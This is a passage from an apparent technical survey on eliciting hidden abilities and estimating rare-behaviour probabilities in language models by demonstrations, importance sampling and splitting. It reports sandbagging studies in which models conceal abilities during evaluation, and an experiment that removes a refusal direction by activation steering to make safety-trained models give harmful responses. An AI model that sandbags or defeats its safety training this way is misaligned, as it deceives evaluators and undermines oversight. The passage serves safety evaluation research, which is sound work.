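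Greenblatt and colleagues removed this uncertainty by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. In the programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model imitated Pythia-1B unless it received the password.

On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred demonstrations. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits, and a model can easily memorise the answer.

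Poor demonstrations limited performance, however many were used. Training on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised performance above Llama-7B's own level but often left it far below the level the password unlocked.

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors in code. It did worse in mathematics, where the model, imitating Pythia-1B, rarely gave a correct answer to reinforce. When a model prompted without the password produced tokens from a fixed random distribution, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Training on demonstrations can work in such cases because it doesn't require the model to succeed first.

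Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned the test into a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed an ability during evaluation. The other team tried to identify those two. One of them, Cedar, hid its ability on many tasks, while the other, Oak, did so only on a set of computer-security challenges. The table combines results from the game and from later analysis.

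| Technique | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | smaller gains than some harmless models | largest gains, but not clearly separate from harmless models |
| Training on one correct demonstration of the same task | full recovery | full recovery |
| Training on a demonstration of a different task | large gains, except after training on noughts and crosses | almost no gain on the hidden task |
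| Training to stop refusing harmful requests | no gain | no gain |

Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities by training models not to refuse, but their training questions were often much closer to the evaluation. Taylor and colleagues also added random noise to the weights to try to disrupt whatever suppressed the ability. The best score with noise averaged about 9% above the ordinary score on tasks where a model was hiding its ability, but also about 4% above it on other tasks.

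Recovering an ability was easier than proving that a model had hidden it. The investigating team correctly classified only one of the five models before it was allowed to use training and only two afterwards, partly because harmless models also improved. Both models that hid abilities came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so other models may behave differently.

Artificially hidden abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover an ability when they trained small models to hide it from the start as when they added the hiding by fine-tuning. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that abilities in earlier hidden-ability models are so easy to recover that success on those models is weak evidence that a technique would work on more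 capable ones.

### Knowing what good behaviour looks like

Elicitation requires someone to describe or produce a good response beforehand, whereas sampling with a checker only requires recognising one when it appears. Picking out a component with weight one in a million takes about 20 bits of information. Six demonstrations, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, supply those bits because their author already knows which behaviour to show. A sampling search gets the same information from about a million checks. A proof checker can therefore accept a proof that nobody could have written as a demonstration, because no mathematician had thought of it.

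This makes elicitation useful when people know the form of a good response but not its content. Developers can't list the faults an agent will leave in future work, but they know what an honest report looks like, so they can write honest reports on planted faults and use them as demonstrations. They still need to check independently, on at least a sample of real tasks, whether the agent's disclosures are accurate.

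When a model may be more capable than the people writing its demonstrations, the Llama-7B result suggests that imitation may draw out much less than its full ability. Taylor and colleagues note that excellent demonstrations of open-ended research may be impossible to produce. Reinforcement learning is an alternative if someone can judge the results. Otherwise, developers must hope that training on easier tasks carries over to harder ones, which it failed to do for Oak.

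### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A model that improves after seeing demonstrations may have learned the skill from them. One demonstration raised Oak's score on the security challenges by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Some of the difference may come from choosing the stage of training with the best test score, which favours lucky results, but the demonstration probably did more than uncover a skill the model was hiding.

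Noughts and crosses is a clear example of training that teaches a behaviour. After training on one winning game, most models won nearly every time. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen, without any general ability to play.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much usable information a model absorbs in training. The cost of an answer is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it. Their measure adds up the extra cost of each training answer, taken before the model trains on it:

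excess description length = Σ (cost of training answer i − average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose encoding each answer takes 2 bits before training and 0.1 bits afterwards. If the number of bits drops after five examples, the model has absorbed about 9.5 bits. If it stays at 2 for 5,000 examples and then drops, the total is about 9,500 bits. Two models can perform equally badly at first but need very different amounts of information to improve. Donoway and colleagues expect revealing a latent ability to take little data, and teaching a new one to take more.

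But needing only a few bits in total doesn't prove that the ability was already there. In noughts and crosses, a player makes at most four moves before only one square is left, so a sequence of winning moves takes fewer than ten bits to specify. Picking out an existing component with weight one in a million takes 20 bits. Teaching a simple new skill can therefore take less information than eliciting a very rare existing one.

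*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) applies a related measure to the hypothesis that post-training mostly brings out what pre-training has already supplied. The measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target performance when given access to the model. Programs of a few kilobytes can adapt pre-trained models to perform well in mathematics, translation and following instructions. Before post-training, strong performance often takes megabytes or gigabytes, while afterwards less than a kilobyte can be enough. But a kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, which could pick out one alternative in 2^8000, so an ability that needs only a short program can still be far too rare to find by sampling.

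Better evidence comes from improvements that the demonstrations couldn't have taught. Greenblatt and colleagues trained hidden-ability models on one group of school and university subjects and often recovered performance in others, even though the demonstrations contained no facts about those other subjects. As a check, they also trained on the weak model's own answers, and correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Honest reporting can be tested in a similar way. If an agent trained on reports about planted faults accurately discloses a different fault in new work, the demonstrations may have taught it to disclose faults, but its knowledge of that fault must have come from elsewhere.

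## Importance sampling: drawing from a different distribution

A new prompt or a little training can make a rare behaviour common, but the changed model's success rate differs from p, the base model's probability of a good response. Developers may still want to know p, because it determines how many draws best-of-N needs and whether reinforcement learning will sample any successes. Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for estimating p from samples from a different distribution.

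Statisticians call the ordinary method, counting successes among n independent draws, plain Monte Carlo. Each draw has variance p(1 − p), so the standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

This is where the earlier figure of about 100/p draws for a relative error of 10% comes from.

### Reweighting the samples

Let q be a proposal distribution, which we sample in place of the base model because it produces good responses more often. Multiplying and dividing each term of p by q gives

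p = Σ q(y | x) × [π_ref(y | x) / q(y | x)], over all good responses y

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight of y. The sum is an average over responses from the proposal q, in which a good response contributes its weight and a bad one contributes zero. To estimate p, we draw n responses from q, add up the weights of the good ones and divide by n. This estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every good response that the base model can give.

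Language models suit this method because one pass through the network gives the probability of any finished response. In the earlier task, the base model gets each of 50 choices right with probability 0.8. Suppose a proposal raises this to 0.98 and changes nothing else. It produces a good response 36% of the time, and each good response has a weight of (0.8/0.98)^50, or 3.9 × 10^-5. Multiplying the two gives the correct p, 1.4 × 10^-5. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 175 draws, compared with 7 million for plain Monte Carlo.

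### The ideal proposal

The best proposal is the base model conditioned on a good response. It gives each good response the probability π_ref(y | x)/p, so every weight equals p and a single draw gives p exactly. But computing its probabilities requires knowing p, and sampling from it requires finding the rare good responses.

For a good behaviour, this ideal proposal is also a policy that developers seek through alignment, because it always responds well and otherwise resembles the base model. A developer who could sample from it would use it directly and have little need to know p. Importance sampling therefore shifts the difficulty of producing rare good responses to finding a proposal.

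The weights matter only for estimation. A proof that passes the checker is equally useful whichever distribution it came from, so someone who needs one good response can ignore the weights.

### How many samples a proposal needs

The earlier measures of coverage apply here, with the ideal proposal as the target policy and the actual proposal as the base model. If C is the average coverage coefficient between the two proposals, the relative error is exactly √((C − 1)/n). For plain Monte Carlo, C is 1/p, which gives the formula above.

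C may overstate the number of samples needed, because a few responses with enormous ratios can make it very large. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that the number is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the average log ratio over responses drawn from the ideal proposal. If t is comfortably larger than the typical fluctuation of the log ratio, the estimate is probably accurate with exp(KL + t) samples and probably far too low with exp(KL − t).

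If the proposal is the base model itself, KL is ln(1/p) and exp(KL) is 1/p, as expected. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that any proposal produces the rare event with probability at least exp(−KL). So a proposal with a smaller KL than the base model's produces it at least as often as the base model. But the paper also shows that a proposal can produce the event many times and still give a bad estimate.

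Coin tosses show how this happens. Suppose we want the probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin give either at least 90 heads or at most 10. This probability is about 3 × 10^-17, half from each side. We use a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time as the proposal. The event now occurs in 58% of samples, but almost always with at least 90 heads, because the biased coin gives 10 or fewer with probability 6 × 10^-78. The estimate settles at half the true value and looks very precise. Its true variance is far greater than plain Monte Carlo's, because a sequence with 10 heads would have a weight of about 10^60.

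Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, warn about this kind of failure, which may not be visible until someone has drawn a massive number of samples. The same failure could occur with language models. If half of the base model's honest reports disclose a fault at the top and half at the end, a proposal that encourages only the first kind will produce an estimate of about half of p.

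The usual check is to estimate the variance from the samples, but Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this is unreliable. For any tolerance, there is a number of samples by which the check will very probably have passed, however hard the problem is. They suggest instead drawing samples until the largest weight's share of the total is small on average, for instance below 1%. This catches cases where a few samples dominate, but it would miss the problem with the biased coin, where none of the observed weights stands out.

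A simple precaution is to draw a share α of the responses from the base model itself and compute every weight as if the response came from the combined mixture. No weight can then exceed 1/α. With α at 10%, the estimate needs at most about ten times as many samples as plain Monte Carlo, however bad the rest of the proposal is. However, if the rest of the proposal misses half of a very rare event, this precaution won't reveal that half.

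### Why weights collapse over long responses

The weight of a response is the product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches multiply. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two models typically differ by about 10% on each token. After 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 3.2. Most weights are then negligible and a few samples determine the estimate, a problem statisticians call weight collapse.

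The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal and approaches one when a single weight dominates. The table assumes that the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution.

| Response length in tokens | Standard deviation of the log weight | Samples per effective sample |
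|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 22,000 |
| 3,000 | 5.5 | about 10^13 |

When estimating p, only variation in the weights of good responses is harmful, because bad responses count as zero whatever their weight. In the task with 50 choices, every good response had the same weight, so the weights did not collapse even though the proposal made good responses 25,000 times as likely. A proposal should therefore change only the choices that determine whether a response is good. If it also changes the tone or vocabulary of a long report, the weights vary for no benefit.

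*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) suggests tempering as an alternative to drawing more samples when the gap between the ideal and actual proposals is too large for the samples available. Tempering narrows the gap by moving from one distribution to the other through a series of intermediate ones.

### Tilting towards a score

Exponential tilting is a common way to build such a series. It uses a score s(y) that measures progress towards the rare event, and multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows with the score:

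π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(λ × s(y)) / Z

Here λ sets the strength of the tilt, and Z, the average of exp(λ × s(y)) over the base model's responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0, the tilted distribution is the base model. Increasing λ moves it gradually towards high-scoring responses.

If the score is the number of heads, tilting a fair coin with λ = ln 9 produces a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 fair tosses is 1.5 × 10^-17. Estimating this probability to within 10% takes about 510 samples with the biased coin as the proposal, compared with about 6 × 10^18 with plain Monte Carlo.

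With a reward as the score, this is the target policy of the KL-penalised reinforcement learning described earlier. For any policy q,

average score − β × KL(q from π_ref) = β × ln Z − β × KL(q from π_λ), with λ = 1/β

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is never positive, so the best policy is the tilted distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) mentions this equivalence, and Dorman and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback and rare-event sampling share this objective. A model trained on a reward therefore approximates the tilted distribution of the model it started from, and can serve as a proposal for importance sampling.

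The trained policy may still be a poor proposal. Training penalises the KL divergence of the new policy from the tilted distribution, but the number of samples needed to estimate p depends on the divergence in the opposite direction. Suppose the target has two equally common kinds of good response and the trained policy produces only one of them. The training objective is then only β × ln 2 below its maximum, but the estimate misses half of p.

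With a pass-or-fail score and p = 10^-6, setting λ = 13.8 makes half of the responses good, but the formula doesn't provide a way to sample from the tilted distribution. Tilted coin tosses are easy to simulate because each toss contributes separately to the score. In a language model, the tilted probability of the next token depends on the scores of every possible continuation of the response, and there are too many to list.

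### Raising the threshold in rounds

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal distribution from samples. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues present it in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* as a way both to simulate rare events and to optimise. When the method is applied to a language model, each round has three steps.

1. Draw a batch of responses from the current proposal, which at first is the base model, and score them.
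2. Set a threshold that the top tenth of the batch passes, or use the score that defines the rare event if at least a tenth of the batch already reaches it.
3. Refit the proposal to make the responses above the threshold more probable, counting each one in proportion to its importance weight.

The rounds stop once the threshold reaches the rare event. A fresh batch from the last proposal then gives the estimate of p.

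The refitting step approximately minimises the KL divergence between the ideal proposal and q, which is the same as maximising the average of ln q(y | x) over the ideal proposal's responses. The weighted samples above the threshold approximate that average, so refitting amounts to fine-tuning on the selected responses.

Without the weights, this method is almost the same as repeated best-of-N fine-tuning, in which a developer keeps the best of every N responses (ten, for example), trains the model to imitate them and repeats the process. The weights keep the target fixed as the base model's distribution conditioned on passing the threshold. Without them, each round builds on the previous round's selection, and the model may narrow to a few kinds of high-scoring response. That may be acceptable when searching for one good response, but it gives a poor estimate.

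Graded scores can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. If each refit exactly reproduced the top tenth of the previous model's responses, six rounds of 1,000 draws, or 6,000 in total, would reach responses that the base model gives one time in a million. The reduction is even larger for coin tosses. Starting from a fair coin, it takes about seven rounds to reach 90 heads in 100 tosses, which a fair coin produces with probability near 10^-17. Refitting to the selected sequences raises the probability of heads on every toss, so the proposal soon produces sequences with more heads than any it was fitted to.

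A language model may generalise less well. Selecting the highest-scoring tenth of an early batch may also fail to lead to good responses, for example if that tenth consists of reports that sound candid but leave out the fault. Scoring errors also accumulate. Six rounds that each make the selected responses ten times as common can make a rare response that is wrongly scored highly a million times as common, as much as best-of-N could with a million draws.

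With a pass-or-fail score, the method can't make a useful refit until it draws a success, which takes 1/p draws on average. Until then, every response fails, so the choice of the top tenth is arbitrary. Learning a graded score from the base model's own successes requires the same wait, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out. The information for a graded score has to come from another source, such as the partial credit that Sun and colleagues gave a program for each test tape it handled correctly.

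### Rare outputs from random prompts

Wu and Hilton ran an early test of these methods on small transformer language models with one, two or four layers. The models always output their most probable next token, so the randomness came from the prompt. Wu and Hilton drew the prompt's tokens independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token.

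"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" first ran each model on 2^32 random prompts, about 4 billion, to measure the true probabilities of output tokens. For each model and prompt distribution, it then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model only 2^16 times, about 65,000, so plain Monte Carlo would nearly always have returned zero.

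Two of the methods used importance sampling. One tilted the token distribution at each prompt position separately, using gradients to estimate which tokens made the target output more likely. The other tilted the distribution over whole prompts by the target token's score and explored it with a random walk, so it could use combinations of tokens, such as two that matter only when they match.

Two other methods fitted a distribution to the network's internal values or output scores on ordinary prompts and extrapolated into its tail, without searching for prompts that triggered the output. Importance sampling was more accurate on average than either. Of the importance sampling methods, separate tilting did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. The simplest extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same number for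 every token.

Importance sampling has to find at least one prompt that triggers the output, and Wu and Hilton give an example where this is infeasible. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, no practical search will find an input with a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a method that operates on the network's internal activations instead of text.

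These experiments covered only single-token outputs, so they avoided the weight collapse that long responses can cause. They are most useful for comparing methods, because the researchers knew the true probabilities, down to one in a billion.

### Steered models as proposals

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a fixed request. They first drew 10,000 responses from each of five safety-trained models to each of 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models. The table compares these draws with one response in which the model always picks its most probable token.

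| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with a harmful response in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which responses were harmful, and with 10,000 draws per request even rare false alarms could inflate the last column.

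To make harmful responses common, the researchers used activation steering, which changes a network's internal values while it generates text. They computed a refusal direction as the difference between the average internal values on harmful and harmless requests. Removing part of this direction at every layer made the model refuse less often.

Two techniques can keep the steered model close to the original. The first mixes the two models' probabilities for each token. The second uses the steered model for the first few tokens and the original for the rest. After the switch, every token's ratio is exactly 1, so the rest of the response adds no variation to the weights. This should work well when the opening words determine whether the model complies. Mixing limits the weights less effectively on long responses. If the two models are mixed equally, each token's ratio is at most 2, but the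 bound on the product over 100 tokens is 2^100.

The researchers used 10% of the requests to try a grid of settings for steering strength, mixing and switching. They used the cross-entropy objective to choose one setting for all the requests. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain draws. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo.

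They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain draws contained no harmful response, so it mainly tested probabilities of about 10^-4 and above. Some published estimates are far smaller, down to 5 × 10^-12, and plain sampling can't check them. A proposal that missed one kind of harmful response would make such estimates too low. Both methods also used the same judge, so their agreement isn't evidence that the judge was right.

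The estimates also show how strongly p depends on wording. The researchers had a model write 25 paraphrases of each request without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19%. Plain sampling on a subset of 100 requests supported the general pattern. In 100 draws, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

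### Path sampling on a model of children's stories

Dorman and colleagues sampled tilted distributions without building a new model. They studied how often a version of TinyStories, an 8-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. They scored difficulty with a standard readability formula that rises with the average length of words and sentences, and capped the score at 15, just above the level of a university student. Each sample was a 100-token continuation of the same opening about a rhinoceros.

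Transition path sampling, a method from chemical physics, starts with one response, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new response has a higher tilted score, it replaces the old one. If its score is lower by d, it replaces the old one with probability exp(−λd). Repeating this many times produces responses from the tilted distribution. Because the model itself writes each new ending, its probabilities cancel out of the replacement rule, so the method works even if a developer can only request completions.

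The researchers used ten strengths of tilt in each direction and increased them gradually, so that each stage began with responses close to the ones it needed. They then combined all the samples with 200,000 ordinary ones in a single estimate, treating the whole collection as draws from a mixture of tilted distributions. The calculation needs the constant Z for each tilt, and because neighbouring distributions overlap, the researchers could solve for all the constants together.

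For comparison, the researchers drew about 4 million ordinary responses, using about as many tokens as the path samples. The combined estimate reached probability densities several orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could, and its relative error bars were much narrower in the tails. But the path samples had not fully converged. Doubling the number of steps changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

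Surprisingly, many of the rare responses that scored as hardest to read weren't sophisticated prose. In one, a character's name turned into a single syllable repeated dozens of times, which the formula scores as a very long word. Once the repetition had begun, the model gave continuing it a fairly high probability. Strongly tilted runs often got stuck on such responses because a new ending would almost always score lower. A flawed score could similarly trap a sampler searching for good responses.

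Dorman and colleagues caution that tilting on a pass-or-fail property doesn't work, because the distribution can't shift gradually. While the current response fails, every failing replacement scores the same, so the sampler accepts them all and moves among ordinary responses until it reaches a success by chance. They suggest tilting on a graded substitute, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. Sampling works better when it starts from a known success, since the sampler can keep the opening and try new endings. That could help someone explore variations on one good response, but they would need another way to find that response first.

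### From unwanted to wanted responses

Most of this work studies outputs that developers want to prevent, but the same formulas apply to good ones. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a coding agent discloses a fault without being asked. The developer could add a request for disclosure to the agent's prompt and use the resulting distribution as the proposal. For each report that discloses the fault, the developer would compute its probability with and without the request. The weighted average estimates p for unprompted disclosure, even if no report written without the request has ever disclosed the fault.

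But the agent may word a requested disclosure differently from a spontaneous one, which would make the estimate too low. Including the request only while the agent writes the first few sentences, like the switch between steered and original models, would reduce the mismatch. An underestimate for harmful responses gives false reassurance, and one for good responses may lead a developer to give up on sampling that would have worked.

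Steering's success at eliciting harmful responses may not carry over as well to good ones. Safety training often suppresses harmful responses that the model can already write, so removing one internal direction can bring them back. A good behaviour may have no single direction that controls it. If it needs an idea that the model almost never produces, there may be no nearby model that produces it often, and nobody has examples from which to compute a direction.

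Estimating how often a model behaves harmfully can be useful in itself, because a developer may delay a release based on the estimate. But knowing that a model responds well one time in a million doesn't make it respond well more often. To get good responses more often, the developer has to use the proposal in place of the base model, if it is good enough, or train on the proposal's responses. When no good proposal is available, a developer can keep sampling the base model and devote more of the sampling budget to promising partial responses, as *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) does.

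## Splitting: reaching a rare response in stages

Splitting leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged but changes how often each partial sample is continued. A program runs many samples in parallel and ranks them by a score that measures progress towards the rare event. It copies samples that have made progress and drops others, and the copies then continue independently. How much computation this saves depends mainly on how well the score measures progress.

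Physicists invented the method to study radiation shields. A thick shield might let through one particle in a million, so a program that simulates particles one at a time spends nearly all its computing time on particles that stop inside. Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, gave an early account of sampling methods for this problem, and Kahn and Harris published splitting in 1951. According to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020), John von Neumann had the idea earlier, in unpublished work on the Manhattan Project, and researchers mostly forgot it until the 1990s. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) also credits Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth, who used it in the 1950s to study the shapes of polymer molecules.

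### A small probability as a product

Suppose a shield has six layers, and each layer stops 90% of the particles that reach it. A particle then has a one in a million chance (0.1^6) of getting through. If a program simulates 1,000 particles, about 100 pass the first layer. The program replaces each of these with ten copies, so about 1,000 particles enter the second layer, and it repeats this before each remaining layer. About 100 particles come out of the far side, whereas 1,000 ordinary simulations would almost certainly have produced none.

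The same approach works for other rare events if a graded score s measures progress. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K so that reaching the last level is the rare event. A sample that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K−1)

This equation is exact no matter where the levels are set. Each factor is much larger than p and therefore much easier to estimate, and the product of the observed pass rates estimates p.

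### Choosing the levels from the samples

Placing the levels well requires knowing in advance how hard each one is to reach. In *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, Cérou and Guyader (2007) proposed choosing them during the run instead. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used this adaptive version in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* to estimate how often random inputs make a neural network violate a required property. With a population of N samples, the adaptive version works as follows.

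1. Draw N samples from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that a fixed share of the samples reaches, such as the top tenth. If that score is already past the one that defines the rare event, use the defining score.
3. Multiply the running estimate of p, which starts at 1, by the share of samples that reached the level.
4. Drop the samples below the level and refill the population with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
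5. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the level, until they differ from one another.
6. Go back to step 2 unless the level has reached the rare event.

The changes in step 5 must keep the samples distributed like ordinary samples that score above the level. For finished responses from a language model, the program could do this by using Dorman and colleagues' path sampling and keeping a new ending only if the response still scores above the level.

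If the rare event is impossible, the levels keep rising in ever smaller steps and the run never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero. A developer looking for good responses could use the same rule to decide when to give up, but a run can also stall because the progress score is poor.

### The saving in the ideal case

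Suppose that the program could draw N fresh, independent samples at each level from everything that passed the previous one. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, describes the resulting estimator as a product of independent plain Monte Carlo estimates. If the true pass rate at a level is p₀, the squared relative error of the observed rate is (1 − p₀)/(N × p₀). With K such levels, the errors combine to give

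(relative error)² = (1 + (1 − p₀)/(N × p₀))^K − 1 ≈ K × (1 − p₀)/(N × p₀)

For p = 10^-6 and p₀ = 0.1, there are six levels and the right-hand side is 54/N. A relative error of 10% means a squared relative error of 0.01, so N must be 5,400 and the six levels take 32,400 samples in total. Plain sampling needs about 100 million, roughly 3,000 times as many. The table shows other ways of dividing the same probability.

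| Levels | Pass rate at each level | Samples per level | Total samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 0.0001% | 100 million | 100 million |
| 2 | 0.1% | about 200,000 | about 400,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 29,700 | 89,100 |
| 6 | 10% | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 20 | 50% | about 2,000 | about 40,000 |

A single intermediate level provides most of the saving. For a fixed number of levels, the variance is lowest when all the pass rates are equal, so the adaptive version keeps the same share each time. Bréhier notes that when the population is large, the adaptive version has the same variance as a version with well-placed fixed levels.

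The total number of samples grows with the square of ln(1/p) instead of with 1/p. Reducing p from 10^-6 to 10^-12 doubles both the number of levels and the number of samples per level, quadrupling the total to about 130,000. Plain sampling would need a million times as many samples as it did at 10^-6.

Finding one good response takes far fewer samples than estimating p. With 50 samples at each of the six levels, the chance that no sample passes a given level is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The whole run therefore succeeds about 97% of the time with 300 samples, whereas plain sampling needs about 3.5 million for the same chance.

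These savings require a score with useful levels between failure and success. A pass-or-fail score has only one level, so splitting becomes plain sampling. Bréhier assumes that no two samples have the same score, but many natural scores for text, such as the number of tests a program passes, take only a few values. If every sample has the same score, the algorithm has no basis for choosing which to copy and which to drop.

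The calculation also assumes fresh samples at each level, while a real program only has copies of the survivors. When it splits partly written responses, the model writes new tokens for each copy, but copies of the same survivor share its opening. If all the openings that pass a level have the same prefix value (the chance that the base model will turn them into good responses), the number that pass the next level has the same distribution as with fresh samples. In the earlier task with 50 choices, each right with probability 0.8, this condition would hold if a checker marked every choice. A population of 1,250 would then estimate p to within 10%, with about as much computation as writing 1,250 complete responses, compared with 7 million for plain sampling.

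### Splitting unfinished responses

Real text rarely comes with such a checker. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested splitting without one in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They adapted the weighted ensemble method, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. The program starts N responses with weight 1/N each. At fixed checkpoints, it pauses, groups unfinished responses that have similar prospects, and gives every group about the same number of continuations.

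Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished responses fall into an ordinary group and 10 into a promising one. Each group gets 500 continuations. Within each group, the program picks which responses to continue at random, in proportion to their weights, so it copies each promising response about 50 times and drops about half of the ordinary ones. It then divides each group's total weight equally among its continuations. The promising group's total weight is 0.01, so each of its continuations gets 0.00002, while each ordinary continuation gets 0.00198. At the end, the estimate of p is the total weight of the responses that show the rare behaviour.

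This estimate is unbiased however the program groups the responses. The proof uses the sum of each response's weight times its prefix value. This sum starts at p because every response begins as the same empty text. Writing more tokens doesn't change the sum on average, because a prefix value is the average of the values it can lead to. Copying and dropping don't change it on average either. If a group has total weight W and n continuations, each continuation contributes on average W/n times the group's weighted average prefix value, so together they contribute on average what the group did before. At the end, every prefix value is 1 or 0 and the sum is the estimate, which therefore averages p. The proof requires only that every occupied group gets at least one continuation and that the program never uses information from later in the run.

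An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in a typical run. Liu and colleagues calculate how much variance the copying and dropping add at each checkpoint:

added variance = Σ W² × V / n, over all groups

Here V is the variance of the prefix values within a group. If all the responses in each group have the same prefix value, the copying and dropping add no variance. Good grouping also helps by putting more continuations where the outcome is most uncertain. Suppose that 1% of unfinished responses have a prefix value of 10^-3 and the rest have a prefix value of zero, so p is 10^-5. If one checkpoint separates the two kinds and each kind gets half of the continuations, the estimate needs about 1/48 as many samples as plain sampling. If the score instead separates out a different 1% whose prefix value is zero, half of the continuations are wasted and the estimate needs about twice as many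 samples as plain sampling.

### A gain of two instead of hundreds

The main experiment estimated how often a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories turns toxic when continuing a story about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet and tries to open it. A separate classifier scored toxicity. About a million plain draws gave an estimated probability p of 1.24 × 10^-5. Each run of the weighted ensemble used 14,336 samples.

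The researchers compared several ways of grouping the unfinished stories. One used the toxicity score throughout. Others first grouped stories with similar internal network values, then switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint. The last column of the table shows how many plain samples one weighted-ensemble sample is worth for estimating p. The figures for plain sampling come from the formulas for independent draws.

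| Grouping | Runs with an estimate of zero | Standard deviation of one run's estimate, relative to p | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | 84% | 240% | 1 |
| Random | 91% | 560% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score only | 6% | 390% | 0.38 |
| Internal values at the latest token (layer 3), then toxicity score | 9% | 240% | 1.01 |
| Internal values averaged over all tokens (layer 4), then toxicity score | 3% | 160% | 2.16 |

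The best grouping needed about 2.2 times fewer samples than plain sampling, while the toxicity score alone did worse. Estimating this p to within 10% would take about 8.1 million samples with plain sampling and, at the measured gain, about 3.7 million with the best grouping. In the ideal case, five levels would need about 21,000 samples, nearly 400 times fewer than plain sampling.

Much of the gap arises because a toxicity classifier measures how toxic the text already is, while splitting requires an estimate of how likely it is to become toxic. Early in a story, almost nothing toxic has happened, so stories with very different chances of becoming toxic get similar scores. The program then copies and drops stories almost at random, which adds noise without concentrating effort on the stories most likely to become toxic. Random grouping illustrates the problem, since it can only add variance.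 Internal values contain some early information about where a story is heading, but stories with similar internal values can still have different prefix values.

With the toxicity score alone, 97% of the finished stories were toxic, but the estimates varied more than those from plain sampling. This is probably because many of the toxic stories in a run descended from a few early ones, so the estimate depended on which of those the program happened to copy. The effective sample size, a common warning sign, did not reveal the problem. It depends only on the weights, and it was about 750 both for the best grouping and for the toxicity score alone.

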